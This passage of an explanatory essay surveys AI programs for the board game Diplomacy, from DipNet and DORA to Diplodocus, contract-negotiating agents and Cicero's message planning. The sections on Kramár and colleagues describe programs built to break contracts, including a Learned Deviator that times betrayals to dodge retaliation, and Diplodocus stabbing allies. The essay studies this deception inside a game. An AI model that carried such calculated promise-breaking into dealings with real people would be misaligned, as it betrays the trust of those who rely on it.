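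Builds can also reveal a player's plans. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed several games that a program played for Gray and colleagues. In one, he was impressed that the program, playing Russia, seemed to have agreed on an alliance with Turkey purely through orders. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. Goff thought an army would have been more useful there and wouldn't have warned the Turkish player.

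Friendly orders also lose their meaning if a player directs them at everyone. An expert who reviewed another program for Bakhtin and colleagues complained that it signalled to all its neighbours at once, which was "equivalent to not indicating anything at all".

### Copying people, then searching

DipNet, the program in *No Press Diplomacy*, is a neural network trained on about 156,000 games to predict human players' orders. Its input is the current position and the previous turn's orders, which show who has just helped or attacked whom. It chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. It predicted 61% of individual orders correctly when given the player's real orders for the earlier units, and it predicted all of a player's orders correctly in 23.5% of turns.

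Copying people was enough for DipNet to beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. One copy of DipNet playing against six of Albert, the best of those programs, won 29% of games outright. One Albert against six DipNets won 6%.

The researchers then trained DipNet further by self-play, which didn't make it clearly stronger but did change how it cooperated. They counted how many support orders went to another power's units, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them.

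| Players | Supports that went to another power | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet, copying people | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People helped each other about as often without messages as with them, but their help was effective only a third as often. Some of the ineffective supports were probably only greetings, which this measure counts as failures. For the same reason, the drop after self-play doesn't prove that DipNet became worse at cooperating. It could have been signalling more, although nothing in the study suggests that anyone understood the signals.

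Anthony and colleagues improved self-play with a method called best response policy iteration. For each power, the program samples plausible sets of orders from its network, along with predictions of what the other six powers will do. It tries each set against those predictions, estimates how good the position would be one turn later, and picks the best set. The network then learns to imitate these choices, and the process repeats.

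If each version learned only to beat the one before, training could go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The strongest variant therefore practised against a mixture of all its earlier versions. One copy of this variant scored 19.4% against six DipNets, above the 14.3% that is an equal share among seven players. One DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of the variant.

A weaker variant scored 26.4% against DipNet, better than the strongest variant did, but only 4.5% against six copies of the strongest variant. So the program that did best against trained opponents was not the best against imitators of people. Anthony and colleagues left open how a program could learn to signal through its orders.

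SearchBot, the program from Gray and colleagues, adds a search on every turn to a model of human play. It works in four steps:

1. The human model lists likely sets of orders for each of the seven powers.
2. The program simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it works out how much better or worse each set of orders would have done than its current mix, and adds the difference to a running total called regret.
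3. In the next simulation, each power chooses among its sets in proportion to their regret, ignoring any with a negative total. Regrets of 6, 2 and −3 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0.
4. When the simulations are finished, the program submits a set of orders drawn from its own power's latest mix.

SearchBot judges the outcome of a simulated turn by having the human model play two or three more turns for every player, then estimating the final scores. Looking one turn ahead in this way raised the human model's score against six DipNets from 20% to 51%. SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, where it averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

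SearchBot was much worse at joining a block. When one power was about to win unless the others combined against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In one game Goff reviewed, it played France and went on fighting Germany when it should have helped Italy against the leader. Goff thought SearchBot could fairly be blamed for the solo win that followed.

Gray and colleagues suggest several reasons. A player has many more possible sets of orders late in the game, so the human model's short list may not include any that would stop the leader. They confirmed this in some positions. The model also uses only the board and the latest orders, and may predict badly how a player will respond to an attack.

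### DORA learns from scratch

DipNet, SearchBot and the programs of Anthony and colleagues all started from human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games. It has two neural networks, which start out random. One estimates how each power will finish from a given position, and the other proposes orders. Proposing orders is hard because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets to choose from.

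On each turn of a training game, DORA goes through these steps:

1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each power.
2. DORA uses the same regret method as SearchBot to find an approximate equilibrium among them. It judges the results with its own value network instead of a model of human play.
3. It looks for orders that the network missed. It picks a spot on the map, changes the orders of nearby units at random, and keeps the best such change if it does clearly better against what the other powers are doing. Then it recomputes the equilibrium.
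4. It usually plays the resulting orders, and occasionally a random set from the list so that it sees new positions. Both networks then learn from the equilibrium.

Leaving aside the reward at the end of the game, the value network learns by this rule:

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,V(s)+\alpha\sum_a\sigma(a)\,V(s_a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of position $s$, $\sigma(a)$ is the equilibrium probability of $a$, a combination of all the players' orders, and $s_a$ is the position those orders lead to. $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. DORA therefore estimates the value of every position as if all the players will follow the equilibrium it has found.

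This worked very well with two players. In a popular variant, France and Austria fight alone on the usual map, and a player still needs 18 centres to win. Five of webDiplomacy's leading players at this variant, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games.

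With seven players the results were very different. In these tests, one copy of a program played among six copies of another.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, retrained | 7.5% |
| DORA, retrained | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each scored below 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when playing alone against six copies of the other. SearchBot did far worse, scoring 1.1%, but this result doesn't show that DORA is the better player in general, because SearchBot's six opponents had all been trained the same way.

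The last two rows are the most informative. The two DORAs came from the same training method and differed only in their random starting point. If one had been weaker, the other should have scored above average among six copies of it. Instead, each did badly among copies of the other, so the cause must be how they play together. With only two runs, it's hard to say how often this would happen.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version that started with networks based on human games and took its suggestions from the human model throughout training. Against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000, so further self-play made it worse against human-like opponents. Even the best version scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

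### Why conventions can clash

Bakhtin and colleagues say these results arise because a support must match the move exactly. In the French and Italian attack on Munich from the first section, both players have decided to help throw Germany out, but they can't discuss who will do what.

| | Italy supports France | Italy moves to Munich |
|---|---|---|
| **France moves to Munich** | France takes Munich | The two moves block each other |
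| **France supports Italy** | Nothing happens | Italy takes Munich |

Suppose France and Italy would each rather see the other in Munich than leave Germany there. Then "France moves" and "Italy moves" are both stable conventions, because neither player gains by breaking a convention the other follows. One group of programs might always let France move, and another might always let Italy move. Programs playing within their own group would take Munich every time. But whenever a French player from the first group met an Italian player from the second, both would move and the attack would fail.

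Neither player would be making a mistake by the standards of their own group, and neither could work out the right convention by thinking harder, because France prefers one and Italy prefers the other.

A full game contains many such choices. If two training runs each settled ten of them by coin toss, they would match on all ten only once in 1,024 times. The choices in a real game aren't independent, and a single mismatch rarely ruins a player, but two runs could still end up playing differently.

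In a two-player constant-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a program learns. Let $x$ be the first player's strategy in one equilibrium and $y'$ the second player's strategy in a different one. By the minimax theorem, $x$ guarantees the first player at least $V$ on average, and $y'$ holds the first player to at most $V$. If the two meet,

$$V\ \le\ x^{T}Ay'\ \le\ V$$

so the result is exactly $V$. DORA could learn to play France against Austria in complete isolation and lose nothing by meeting a stranger with different habits. With seven players there is no such guarantee, and much of what a player can win depends on coordinating with somebody.

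Having more than two players isn't enough to cause the problem, since self-play has produced a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold until only two are left, and that the rules forbid collusion. A poker player therefore has much less need to adapt to an opponent's habits.

Some of DORA's trouble with people probably also came from poor play rather than clashing conventions. Three experts reviewed its games against humans for Bakhtin and colleagues without being told which program they were watching. They saw blunders, such as a bizarre opening as Russia and, as France, an attack on its only ally, Italy. One also noticed that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't account for the risk that they would turn against it.

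Another expert thought DORA gave "pretty good" friendly supports but misjudged what people would do. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia weren't going to attack. The expert also thought it didn't allow for spite, which makes sense because DORA was trained only against copies of itself, and they would rarely give up points to punish another player.

### Holding a search near human play

One solution is to penalize the search for departing from human play. The method comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a model of human play gives to a set of orders $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the estimated value of those orders. The search chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

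$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the search has moved from the human model and is zero when the two agree. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the best choice, nothing is gained by shifting a little probability from one set of orders to another. This means that $Q(a)-\lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for all of them. Solving for $\pi(a)$, and dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

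$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b\tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

Each set of orders starts with its human probability, which the search then multiplies by a factor that grows with its value. Suppose a player has three options, and the one that people choose least often is the best:

| | Orders A | Orders B | Orders C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated final score | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Human model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
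| Search with $\lambda=0.1$ | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Search with $\lambda=0.01$ | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Search with $\lambda=0.0001$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If $\lambda$ is large, the program plays much like a person. If it is tiny, the program almost always plays whatever it rates highest.

The formula helps most when two options are equally good, as with the two ways of attacking Munich. The exponential factors are then equal and cancel out, so the search keeps the human probabilities. If French players usually move and Italian players usually support, the program tends to do the same.

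The value of an order depends on what the other six powers do, so the program has to run this calculation for all seven. It repeats the calculation many times, each time evaluating a power's options against the others' choices so far in the simulation.

A single $\lambda$ for every player is a poor compromise, because a low value makes the simulated opponents too unlike people and a high one makes the program copy human mistakes. In each simulation, Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2022, draws a random $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each player, so that some play much like the human model and others play almost purely for points. It then chooses its own orders with $\lambda=0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 for more varied and more human openings.

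Diplodocus learns by self-play much as DORA does, except that it uses this search instead of the unrestricted one and keeps the human model fixed throughout. Cicero uses related planning in games with messages.

### Diplodocus among people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by results to give them less reason to collude.

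The ranking's ratings correct for the strength of each player's opponents and the powers the player was assigned. It covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
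| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Diplodocus has two versions, and training kept High closer to human play than the other. BRBot learned to score as well as it could against a model that imitates people.

The scores show that Diplodocus plays at an expert level, but the margins of error are too wide to say that it is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Because DORA learned without human games, it lost the advantage it had among its own copies, but its score of 13% is still close to the average for any player.

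The tournament provides little evidence about the end of the game. To keep games short, the organizers stopped each one at random, with a 20% chance at the start of every game year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% from 1913. At least 59% of games should have ended before 1913 began, and the contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so even earlier. Many alliances would never have reached the point where one partner could win by betraying the other, and there were fewer chances to see whether Diplodocus would join a block that SearchBot might have spoiled.

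In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how Diplodocus played Germany. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus tended to open with fleets and send them towards Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany's western border, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players didn't take the chance to attack, because a Germany with so many fleets didn't look like a threat to them.

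This combines an undefended border with a build that commits Diplodocus to one course. Diplodocus was proposing an alliance to France and risking its position if France refused. Zijlstra says experienced players learn instead to wait and see who seems friendly, then join that player, which gives steadier results. He suspects they would score better on average by copying Diplodocus, but he doesn't play the full opening himself because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. He does now try for an alliance with France from the start when he plays Germany.

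Zijlstra's account is one player's recollection, published in a collection of surprising AI behaviour, so it probably favours memorable games. The tournament's three expert reviewers disagreed about Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate. One rated it low, another found it very strong in one game but self-defeating in others, and the third rated it good. But all three would rather ally with one version of Diplodocus or the other than with BRBot or DORA.

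Researchers have since tried language models at the no-press game. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model that chooses orders one unit at a time. Further training on Diplomacy data helped much more with this method than when the model had to choose a whole turn's orders at once, where it helped little. The training also moved the model's opening orders when playing England closer to an equilibrium.

These tests used six copies of DipNet as opponents. That is a low standard, since SearchBot had already scored about 50% against the same opponents in 2020. The tests are also a poor measure of cooperation, because a program can do well against DipNet through better tactics alone. The paper's case study is about a feint, in which the model misled an opponent and attacked where the defence was weak.

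### Cooperation or prediction

Another of Zijlstra's games shows why someone might doubt that Diplodocus cooperates at all. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, it moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. Then it built two fleets, which suggested it would expand away from Austria, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. When Zijlstra began to work with it and left himself slightly open, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

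The way Diplodocus chooses its orders does not reward loyalty to allies. With $\lambda=0.0001$, a set of orders worth a tenth of a percentage point more than another has its probability multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the other. So Diplodocus will take almost any stab that it estimates to be even slightly profitable, unless the human model assigns that stab an extremely low probability. This fits one reviewer's complaint that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes wasted the goodwill it had built up.

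Diplodocus also has little ability to return an old favour. It is closely modelled on DORA, whose networks take in only the current position, the previous one and recent orders. If Diplodocus uses the same inputs, help it received three game years ago can affect its decisions only through where the units now stand.

Diplodocus may give friendly supports because people do, since the human model influences every choice it makes. Or it may have learned in training that players who have just received support are less likely to attack. Researchers could test these explanations by removing such supports from the human model before training and checking whether Diplodocus still learns to give them.

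The cooperation is still real. Diplodocus and the French players who left Germany alone both gained a quiet border. Loyalty in Diplomacy often benefits a player for many turns, and a program that estimates values well will stay loyal for as long as it does. One reviewer praised Diplodocus-High for leaving weak allies alive when its units were next to centres it could have taken. Human alliances rest on much the same calculation, although people also feel guilt, as Sharp did when he stabbed his faithful ally.

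Diplodocus therefore cooperates in the sense that it predicts what its partner will do and uses this to find and carry out plans that benefit both sides. Its signals don't commit it to anything afterwards. This didn't hurt it in the tournament, because the players were anonymous and a victim couldn't recognize it in the next game. Someone who played it regularly might do better against it. One reviewer thought that what would make Diplodocus-Low change sides was quite predictable, and that a player who understood this could exploit it.

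## Programs that can make agreements, break them and punish breaches

Diplodocus could only hint at its plans. A program that can make explicit agreements can arrange the exact details of a joint attack, and its partner can check afterwards whether it kept the agreement. Researchers have been building such programs since the 1980s, but for a long time the programs gained little from being able to negotiate.

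### Early negotiators and the 2017 league

*Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* describes Diplomat, an early program by the computer scientist Sarit Kraus and her colleagues. Its five modules are based on parts of a wartime government: a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and an Intelligence service. Other players deal only with the Prime Minister, which can consult the other modules before it answers.

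*Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) reviews this program and two later ones. One, also named Diplomat, treated negotiation as trade and held auctions to decide whose deal to accept. It reportedly did worse than DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate. The other, Diplominator, worked like a bank. It estimated the value of each requested favour, tracked how often each player had helped or attacked it, and stopped helping those who owed it too much.

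In 2017 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest for negotiating programs, added a Diplomacy league. Every entrant used the same program, D-Brane, to choose its orders, and competitors wrote only the negotiating part. A deal could contain two kinds of promise. A power could commit a unit to a particular order on a particular turn, or several powers could agree to stay out of certain provinces. D-Brane always carried out the deals, so entrants could not break them.

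Tan's entry, Agent Madoff, shows how such a program decided. It gives every province a fixed value, which is high for supply centres and for provinces next to them. It also keeps a score for each rival, adding 5 when the rival supports it and subtracting 10 when the rival attacks. When another power asks it to support an attack, it calculates

$$0.2f+0.1(1-s)+0.5(1-n)+0.1s'+0.1f'$$

Here $f$ and $s$ are the friendliness and strength of the power asking for help, $f'$ and $s'$ are those of the power under attack, and $n$ is how much Madoff needs the unit elsewhere. All five range from 0 to 1. Madoff accepts a deal that scores above 0.8, rejects one below 0.4, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the score.

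Suppose Madoff is playing Italy, and France asks for support into Munich. France has been friendly ($f=0.9$) and is fairly weak ($s=0.18$), the Italian army would otherwise just hold ($n=0.5$), and Germany is middling in strength and friendliness ($s'=0.25$, $f'=0.5$). The score is about 0.59, so Madoff agrees about 59% of the time. The formula doesn't account for whether the attack would succeed or where the French army might go next. The last term makes Madoff slightly more willing to help attack a power that has supported it, which is presumably a mistake.

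Madoff's own proposals are defensive. If D-Brane predicts that another power will invade, Madoff proposes a different order that the invader might prefer. If it finds none, it asks a third power for support and offers a favour in return. It rejects every proposal about later turns, which its design treats as too unpredictable. Tan suggested that a better version would also propose joint attacks.

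Dave de Jonge and colleagues, who organized the league, published the results in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018). None of the programs entered in 2017, or in a second contest in 2018, did significantly better than a version that didn't negotiate. The organizers' experiments also showed that coordination improves results in this game, so the entrants were missing gains they could have made.

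### Contracts over orders

Four years later, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reported a method that did find those gains. It gave the no-press programs of Anthony and colleagues the ability to sign contracts, which limit the orders that two powers may give on the next turn. A contract might forbid a French army in Ruhr to enter Burgundy and require an English unit in Brest to move to Gascony. At first the programs always kept their contracts.

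Kramár and colleagues tested two negotiation protocols, which are fixed rules for making and accepting offers. Under Mutual Proposal, the only contract available is peace. Each program chooses which of the others to offer peace, and any two that offer it to each other are bound by it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. A power can be at peace with several others at once.

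Propose-Choose allows much more exact cooperation. Each program may offer each of the others one contract, which lists every order that both powers will give. It then picks one of the offers it has made or received, of which there can be up to twelve. A contract takes effect only if both parties pick it, so a program can have only one partner per turn. A program can also accept either of the two offers between itself and its chosen partner, and the software breaks ties at random. An offer that mostly benefits the proposer is likely to lose to a fairer one from another program, much as players outbid each other in the majority game.

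### What a deal is worth

Under either protocol, a program values a deal by simulating the next turn. For a peace contract between France and Italy, the French program does this:

1. It samples likely orders for all seven powers many times, as if nobody had made a deal. A neural network estimates France's chance of winning from each resulting position, and the program averages these estimates.
2. It goes back to the same samples and replaces any French or Italian orders that would break the peace with ones that respect it. Then it averages again.
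3. It offers peace if the second average is higher.

The two averages share most of their orders, so the difference between them comes mainly from the peace rather than sampling luck. The program assumes that the other five powers make no deals with one another, which is often wrong but keeps the calculation manageable.

Propose-Choose is harder to carry out because there are far too many possible contracts to check. The seven powers together have between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders in a turn, and a contract can pair any set of orders from one side with any set from the other. The program therefore samples plausible orders for both powers and keeps those that look good for the two together. If it keeps 30 sets for each side, it has 900 contracts to compare.

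It compares them with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the two sides' chances of winning under a deal, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ their chances without one. Among the deals that benefit both sides, the rule picks the one with the largest product of gains:

$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0)$$

Suppose France has a 15% chance of winning without a deal and Italy has 10%. They are considering three contracts:

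| Contract | France's chance | Italy's chance | France's gain | Italy's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France takes Munich | 23% | 11% | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Italy takes Munich | 17% | 15% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| France takes Munich and withdraws from Piedmont | 19% | 13% | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The rule picks the last contract. The first would give the pair a larger total gain, 9 points instead of 7, but nearly all of it would go to France, and Italy could easily find a better offer. Measuring one side's gains on a different scale wouldn't change the choice, because it would multiply every product by the same number.

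Now suppose Austria offers Italy a deal that would raise Italy's chance to 12%. Italy's gains from a deal with France are then measured from 12%. The first contract is now worse for Italy than Austria's offer. The second has a product of 2 × 3 = 6 and the third 4 × 1 = 4, so the rule now gives Munich to Italy. Italy gets better terms from France because it has another offer.

The program estimates these alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven powers. In each round, it finds the best deal for every pair and raises a player's no-deal value if that player could do better with someone else. It changes the values gradually so that the simulated players don't keep switching partners.

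### Gains over silent programs

Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each possible mix of negotiating and silent programs. Both kinds chose their orders the same way when they had no deal, so any difference in their results came from negotiation. The negotiators' advantage grew with their number. They won up to 2.49 times as often as silent programs under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts.

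When six negotiators play against one silent program, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the time and the silent program about 6.3%. An equal share would be about 14.3%. The silent program therefore loses about eight percentage points, but each negotiator gains only a little over one, because six of them divide that loss.

Kramár's negotiators also had an advantage over the 2017 entrants, because they all used the same method and the same estimates of who was winning, and so tended to agree on which deals were fair. Agent Madoff had to bargain with other people's programs, and it estimated what they would accept by assuming that they used its own formula. Kramár's method is probably better, since it evaluates a deal by its effect on the board, but the two sets of results don't show how much of the improvement comes from negotiating with near-copies.

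### When nobody enforces the contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let some of the programs break their contracts. The simplest, the Simple Deviator, negotiates like the others but ignores the contract when it chooses its orders. It doesn't try to exploit its partner or even assume that the partner will keep the deal. It still did significantly better than programs that kept their word, because only its partners limited their orders to what the contract allowed.

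The Conditional Deviator breaks a contract when it expects to gain by doing so. On each turn, it assumes that its partner will keep the deal and looks for its best orders, both with and without the contract's restrictions. It then plays whichever set has the higher estimated value. Suppose France has promised to withdraw from Piedmont in return for Italian support into Munich. France has a 19% chance of winning if it keeps the deal and a 20% chance if it takes Munich with Italy's help but stays in Piedmont. A French Conditional Deviator would break its promise because that gives it the higher chance of winning.

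Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators. The honest negotiators were very easy to cheat because they treated contracts as binding and kept signing new ones with a program that had just broken the last. A person would normally stop after being cheated once or twice.

The Conditional Deviator also looks only one turn ahead and relies on a network trained on games without negotiation, so its estimates leave out the harm of losing a partner's trust. This omission doesn't matter against partners who never lose trust.

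### Refusing to deal and hitting back

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. A Binary Negotiator starts out honest, but if a partner breaks a contract with it, it refuses all further deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the offender lose. Let $V_i$ be its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ the offender's. After the breach, it chooses the orders with the highest value of

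$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the program gives to punishment. At zero it does not punish at all, and at very high values it would give up its own chance of winning to stop the offender from winning. Kramár and colleagues used 1, so the program values lowering the offender's chance by a point as much as raising its own by a point. If several partners have cheated, it subtracts all of their chances.

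Refusing to deal greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, but they could still come out ahead when only a few of the players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctions worked much better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. With honest partners, both kinds of defender behave exactly like ordinary negotiators, so they lose nothing by being ready to respond.

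Only the victim of a breach responds to it. If France cheats Italy, a Sanctioning Agent playing Germany will keep signing contracts with France until France cheats Germany too. Conditional Deviators break deals so readily that they probably make several enemies early in the game, and an agent that cheated more selectively would meet less resistance.

### Who pays for a punishment

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose between two sets of orders after a breach:

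| Orders | Its own chance | Offender's chance | Everyone else's chance | Own minus offender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best orders | 15% | 20% | 65% | −5 |
| Attack on the offender | 13% | 12% | 75% | +1 |

The punishing power loses two points by attacking, the offender loses eight, and the other five powers gain a total of ten without doing anything. Punishment in Diplomacy is therefore a public good, like holding a stalemate line. In the Gifting game of Hughes and colleagues, software fined players who broke their contracts, so no player had to sacrifice anything to punish them.

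A player who cared only about winning would not retaliate, because the breach has already happened. The Sanctioning Agent attacks anyway because Kramár and colleagues fixed its response in advance. This makes the threat credible, but the experiment doesn't show why a program that learns from its own results would keep carrying it out. Kramár and colleagues recognized that a learning program might start breaking contracts itself, or stop punishing because punishment weakens its own position, more so when there are more offenders. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite in one. In simpler games, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be fully stable.

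Permanent revenge could also keep players from joining to block a leader. Suppose Turkey is about to win, and Italy and France could stop it together, raising each one's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If France has cheated Italy earlier, an Italian Sanctioning Agent with $\alpha=1$ calculates no benefit from this plan, because it subtracts France's 10 points from its own. Hucknall complained of the same habit in human players. Kramár and colleagues measured only how often each kind of program won, so their results don't show whether grudges let a third power win more often. They also didn't test a program that forgives the way Sharp's faithful ally did.

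### Deviators that learn to wait

A Sanctioning Agent never stops punishing an agent that breaks a contract with it, so a deviator can cheat each one only once and has to decide when. Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator to work out the timing. It keeps all its contracts until, on the same turn, the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and a measure of how much retaliation could hurt it is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

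The measure of retaliation is the smaller of two numbers: the chance of winning that the strongest contract partner would have after the breach, and the combined chance of all the remaining players. Some invented positions show how it works:

| Position | Deviator | Strongest partner | Everyone else | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Partner almost beaten | 55% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
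| Only two powers still matter | 55% | 42% | 3% | 3% |

A partner that is almost beaten can't do much harm. In the last row the partner is strong, but it can hardly win except at the deviator's expense. The two would soon be fighting anyway, so the partner's threat to turn hostile does little to deter the deviator.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers had one Learned Deviator play against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds they tried. These are the results for the best pair under each protocol:

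| | Peace contracts | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Deviator's advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after deviating | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% is tiny, like winning about 14.5% of games when each opponent wins about 14.3%. Some of this advantage may be luck, since the researchers picked the best of many settings. But the Learned Deviator considers only two features of the position, and a more capable program might find better opportunities.

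Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, stress how honest the sanctions made the deviator, but the share of contracts it kept is a poor guide to how far a partner can trust it. Programs can sign contracts on every turn, so one that keeps hundreds of unimportant promises and breaks the one that decides the game still has a nearly perfect record. The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract. The breach may not have caused all those wins, because the program waited for positions where it was probably already doing well.

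Late breaches are hard to deter because sanctions work by making the rest of the game worse for the offender. With peace contracts, the average breach came about four-fifths of the way through the game, when little play remained and the victim was likely to be too weak to punish the offender. Calhamer recommended the same timing, and Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes follow it too. They think this may be because the game's design rewards late breaches whoever is playing.

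A stronger punishment within the game wouldn't solve this, because a player who is about to win no longer has to fear it. The offender would have to lose something after the game ends. Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same programs meet in many games, or giving them a reputation that carries over from one game to the next. They didn't test either idea.

### Promises too simple to argue about

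Sanctions succeed in Kramár's experiments partly because the programs make contracts in a formal language that rules out misunderstandings. Each contract lists exactly which orders it allows, and all players see one another's orders at the end of the turn, so a victim always knows whether a partner has cheated. People make vaguer promises, such as "I'll help you in the south", and may honestly disagree later about whether they kept them. The Californian players Calhamer heard about, who tried enforceable alliances, spent their whole game on arguments like this. A Sanctioning Agent that misread a vague promise would start a permanent war with an honest ally.

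The contracts also last only one turn. Two programs can keep renewing a peace, but only while each expects to gain from it on the next turn. France can't promise to build no fleets for three years, and Italy can't lend support now in return for a centre later. Many human alliances depend on such exchanges. The 2017 league did allow deals about future turns, although Agent Madoff refused them all.

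Every contract has exactly two parties. If England, France and Germany need thirteen units in the right places to stop a leader, separate peace contracts can keep them from attacking one another, but no power can promise to send armies only if the other two do. The league's rules were less restrictive here too, since they let any number of powers agree to keep out of a province.

No people played in these experiments, and the programs' style of play may not suit human players. Staying close to human play helped Diplodocus work with strangers. Kramár's programs began by imitating human games, but nothing in their later training kept them close to human play. A person might also respond differently to a broken promise, by forgiving it, warning the other players, or pretending not to have noticed.

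Other researchers are now studying deception in negotiation separately from Diplomacy. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) announces plans for a contest in which programs negotiate in pairs and try to mislead each other. The rules of the 2017 league had made such deception impossible.

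## Programs that negotiate with people

Kramár and colleagues' negotiating programs chose from contracts in a formal language and never played against people. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English with players who may be lying to it. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how it works in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). One part of the program plans orders, and another writes messages to suit the plan.

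### From a plan to a message

Cicero writes its messages with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by later standards. Its makers trained the model further on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. A model trained only to imitate those messages would often discuss impossible moves or propose bad ones. Cicero therefore also gives its model an "intent", a list of orders for the sender and the recipient, to guide what it writes. If the intent has England supporting a French army into Belgium, the model might write to France offering that support.

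To train the model this way, the researchers needed to know which orders each human message referred to. Players lie and change their minds, so the orders they gave at the end of the turn weren't a reliable guide. Instead, the researchers trained another model to infer the orders from the conversation. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, which they found by estimating how likely somebody was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn.

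During a game, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the other players' orders. It starts from a model of human play that reads the conversation as well as the board, then applies a version of the planning method that keeps Diplodocus close to human play.
2. It chooses the orders that do best against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what the players have said.
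3. It picks orders to suggest to the player it is writing to. From the orders that this player might plausibly give, it takes the ones that help Cicero most.
4. The language model drafts messages from the two sets of orders, and filters reject the bad drafts.
5. It recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it submits its latest orders.

Negotiations are private, so Cicero also has to allow for what each player doesn't know. If it is arranging with Austria to attack Turkey, it has to leave that conversation out when it predicts Turkey's orders. It therefore predicts each player's orders separately, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player.

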